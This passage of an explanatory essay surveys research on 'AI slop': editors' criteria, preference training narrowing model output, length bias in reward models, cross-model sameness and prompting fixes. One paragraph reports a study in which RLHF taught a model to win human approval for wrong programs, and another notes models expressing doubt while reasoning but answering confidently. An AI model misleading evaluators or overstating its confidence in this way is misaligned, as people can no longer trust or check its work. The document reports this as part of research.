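The two rucksack sellers wanted different things but got the same description, because a model given a short request produces its usual answer. Models' usual answers share a recognisable style, and some readers call a text slop as soon as they notice that style. Editors who read more closely object to both the style and the content.

### What editors mark as slop

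Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people who work in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy to define slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned false statements and seven repetition. After five professional copy editors had tried out a first list, the researchers settled on seven faults:

| Theme | Fault | What it means |
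|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Density | Little information for the number of words |
| | Relevance | Material that doesn't help with the task |
| Quality of information | Factuality | Errors and invented claims |
| | Bias | A slant that is out of place, or a missing point of view |
| Style | Structure | Repetition and stock sentence patterns |
| | Coherence | Poor organisation |
| | Tone | Wordy, unnatural or needlessly complicated language |

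Three of the editors then marked these faults in news articles and in short answers to search questions. People wrote some of the articles and models wrote the rest, sometimes with instructions to avoid sounding like AI. Between any two editors, 64 to 80 per cent of the passages one highlighted in the articles overlapped with passages the other highlighted.

The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between −0.12 and 0.11. A measure better suited to unevenly split verdicts gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor. The editors gave this verdict before marking any faults, so it was partly a first impression.

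Each of the seven faults made a text more likely to be judged "slop", with irrelevance, low density and tone most strongly linked to that judgment. Padding and style mattered most in news articles, while errors and poor structure mattered most in the short answers.

Software could not reproduce the editors' verdicts well. The best statistical classifier used only sentence structure. Given one text that editors had called slop and one that they hadn't, it would pick the slop about 68 per cent of the time. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' guide but were far more lenient, calling only 3 to 8 per cent of the texts slop, compared with about 34 per cent for the editors. When GPT-5 did flag a text, the editors' label agreed 38 per cent of the time, hardly better than picking texts at random. But GPT-5 agreed with the editors about as well as they agreed with each other, so the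 low agreement may be due as much to the vague label as to the model.

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 newer models 112 writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, up to ten times each, and counted surface features in the output. Words once typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", were no more common in the typical model's output than in human writing. The models also used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts, but every model used far more em dashes than the human texts did.

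The answers still began alike. On average, about five of ten answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the same task started with the same five words, compared with about seven from the much stronger Claude Fable 5. The figure was six for GPT-5.4 Mini and seven and a half for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out greetings such as "Hi Carol" lowered these figures only slightly. Roongta and colleagues also combined their counts into a single slop score, but it had almost no relation to which texts website visitors found sloppier. There were too few votes to show whether the score or the voting was at fault, so the counts are better evidence of repetition than of slop.

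### From a rater's choice to a habit

Much of this style comes from preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that human or automated judges rate higher. A common version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and works like this:

1. Developers train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing.
2. They train it further on example answers, so that it responds to a request and doesn't merely continue it.
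3. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a judge picks the better one.
4. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that judges pick.
5. They adjust the first model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

A method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and learns from the choices directly.

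Any quality that influences the choice in step 3 can become a habit in step 5. Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two 500-word answers about a tax rule, which is enough time to read both but not to look up the rule. The rater will probably pick the one that reads smoothly, covers more points and sounds confident, and the training data won't show whether it won because it was correct.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters also favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from an existing collection in which raters had given both answers the same score for correctness. They then used a base model to calculate how probable each text was, as a measure of how typical it was, and fitted

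reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the text).

α would be zero if familiarity made no difference, but it was clearly above zero, at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

The effect on the trained model follows from a little algebra. If several answers are equally good, and p is the probability of one of them in the base model, preference training makes its new probability proportional to p^γ, where

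γ = 1 + α/β

and β is the strength of the penalty in step 5. Since γ is greater than 1, common answers become more common. With four equally good story openings and invented probabilities, the result looks like this:

| Opening | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

A slight preference for opening A can make opening D disappear, even if no rater dislikes D. That preference may be reasonable, because familiar wording is often clearer. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), for instance, found that people tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had polished, mainly because they were clearer and more exciting. But even if such a preference slightly improves each answer, it can make answers more alike when it is applied to millions of them.

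### Variety lost before anyone votes

Preference training is not the only cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of small open models. The figures are averages over 15 kinds of task, as a share of the base model's variety:

| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Training on tasks a program can check | Variety left |
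|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Both versions lost more variety from the example answers in step 2 than from preference training. The Think version lost the most, and its examples came from only two other models. Those models may have been through preference training themselves, in which case some of the sameness came indirectly from preference training. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in another open model, Tulu 3. On their scale, the variety of its poems was 45.4 per cent in the base model, 20.8 after the example answers and 10.8 after DPO.

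A judge model rated the trained Olmo models' stories above the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. But training reduced the variety of stories in 16 attempts from the equivalent of 6.9 different ones to 2.6. Over the same stages, the Think version's wording became more varied. This combination may explain why the newer models in *SlopBench* have a rich vocabulary and still seem repetitive.

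### Long and sure of itself

Longer answers are strongly linked with higher ratings, even when nobody names length as a priority. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people answered a survey about what they valued in AI answers, which did not ask about length, and then rated some answers. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for the same increase in relevance and 1.58 for coherence.

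A preference for longer answers doesn't prove that raters were fooled, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Raters also don't always pick the longer text. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two texts was also the better one in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, yet human judges chose the better one only 66.9 per cent of the time. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), however, the preferred medical answers were longer than the rejected ones and tended to do worse on safety.

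Raters in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) gave longer answers higher ratings, and they spent less time on each comparison as the session went on. The study doesn't show that the quickest judgements relied most on length, but raters who spend less time have less opportunity to check anything besides length.

Reward models can then exaggerate raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features such as length, jargon and vagueness. These features had a correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked what the reward models favoured. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even leading reward models still have biases, including one towards particular models' writing styles that a simple correction cannot remove.

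*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how preference training can do harm when people can't easily check an answer. The training raised people's approval of a model's work without necessarily making it more correct. People judging its programs made mistakes in 31.3 per cent of cases before the training and 45.7 per cent after it, mostly by accepting programs that were wrong. The fault lay in what the training rewarded. When the researchers used a more accurate reward, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

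### Time is a river

Models from different companies also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as identical. For 79 per cent of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

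*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the answers are concentrated but argues that the measurement overstates it. The original study compared its figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request are bound to be more similar than that, even if one calls time a river and the other a thief. Of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

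Their other objection is that nobody had given people the same metaphor task. "Time is a river" is ancient, and people might choose it as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but dropped it because they suspected most participants had used a language model.

Studies that compare models with people mostly find that the models' output is more alike. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on Reddit in response to the same kind of prompt. The models' plots were consistently more similar to each other than the people's were, and the leading models in particular converged on a generic average story. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found the same on standard creativity tests.

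*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found, by contrast, that AI texts imitating prize-nominated fiction varied more within each genre than the human originals, though this may be because juries nominate similar books. With a basic prompt, newer models did not produce notably more varied texts than older ones.

### Asking for five at once

Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", and three times in a row it wrote about a woman called Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. When they asked for five stories at once, each with its probability, the plots varied. In one, a friend announced by email that he was moving to Patagonia; in another, the last star in the universe went out; and in a third, a DJ collapsed behind his turntables.

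They call this method verbalized sampling. The idea is that the most typical answer to a request for one story is the typical story, while the most typical answer to a request for a range of stories is a range. People rated how different pairs of results were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
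| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list worked nearly as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling was no better than asking for all the answers. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from verbalized sampling as smaller ones, so prompting may recover more variety from a better model.

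Other prompts help too. Giving the model an invented author's biography cut the similarity of the imitation prize fiction from 0.682 to 0.580. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not fix the sameness of the stories in Thennal D K and Hatzel's study.

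Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompts and settings alone cannot solve the problem, but their main test switched off the model's reasoning rather than asking for several answers. Developers can also address it during training. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model using several correct approaches to maths and coding problems, partly because a model that keeps trying the same solution stops learning.

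These methods are most useful to people who want to choose among several drafts. Someone who posts the first answer without reading it has no reason to request more, so a model's default output matters more for slop.

### Plain and empty

A more varied or less recognisable text can still have nothing to say. *On Slop*, an essay by a blogger who drafts posts with Claude, separates two things that people call slop: bad thought, which is shallow, contradictory or incoherent, and a recognisable style. They often occur together, but each can exist without the other. The owner of the outdoor shop might publish this:

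> More than a rucksack, it's a promise of adventure. But here's the thing: the zips jam in frost.

It has the style, and it also tells customers what they need to know. The seller who has never handled the rucksack could ask for plain language and get this:

> The rucksack has zips and several pockets. It is suitable for carrying things.

Generated text about rucksacks can avoid sounding like AI and still not help anyone choose one. Thane Ruthenis's disappointment with Deep Research was likewise about usefulness rather than style. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Ruthenis suspects that people often judge how clever a model is by its personality, which developers can improve separately from its intelligence.

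The blogger tried to remove both faults from a paragraph arguing that someone as successful in as many fields as Arnold Schwarzenegger should occur less than once among eight billion people. At first, one model wrote five new versions and another picked the best, but the blogger thought the chosen version was worse than the original. The blogger then used a program that rejected any edit that added a stock phrase, and several models that each checked for one kind of faulty reasoning. In a blind test on 40 paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the results to a model's ordinary rewrites and liked them about as much as the human originals.

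That is encouraging, though the blogger was the only judge and spent about 300 dollars on the experiments in a month. The finished Schwarzenegger paragraph has no stock phrases, but its argument still has a gap. It states that the expected number of such people is below one, which depends on how strongly the talents go together, and it gives no figure for that.

### Will models that notice their mistakes produce less slop?

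*Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, a post on an internet forum, predicts that models will write better as they improve at metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. People stop to check whether a conclusion is sound or whether they have drifted from the question. According to the post, models do this less often and less well, so they leave in errors they could have caught.

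The post cites a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues that compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more time evaluating their approach, while the models often rechecked claims they had already verified. In another study, models reviewing their own work tended to repeat the same error, but a modest amount of training in criticism brought large gains in mathematics. Models also seem to have information about their own reliability that they don't use. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model's internal probabilities match its accuracy better than its stated confidence does.

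The counterargument is that training may do little to reward a model for using this information. In coding, a program can test the result, so noticing a mistake leads to a higher reward. In conversation, a person usually rates the answer by reading it, so an answer that only looks good can earn as much reward as one that is good. Better self-monitoring would then reduce slop a great deal in code but only slightly in conversation.

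Some evidence supports this. The forum post cites a test in which models trained to reason were often worse than others at declining to answer questions that had no answer or lacked information. Some expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. How raters respond to doubt is less clear. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, refusals and disclaimers lowered an answer's score by about two points, but cautious wording did not lower it, so a model could probably admit uncertainty without losing approval.

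A model also has to identify what readers would object to. The three models Shaib and colleagues tested missed most of what editors called slop, and *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that models' judgments of what matters in a text largely match each other but only weakly match people's. A second model used as a critic may therefore miss the same padding as the first.

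Code and conversation both have some qualities that a test can check and others that it can't, so the division between them is too simple. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether anyone needs the change, and it can look up some of the facts in an essay. The security reports sent to curl improved mainly in what a test can check, becoming far more accurate but hardly more concise.
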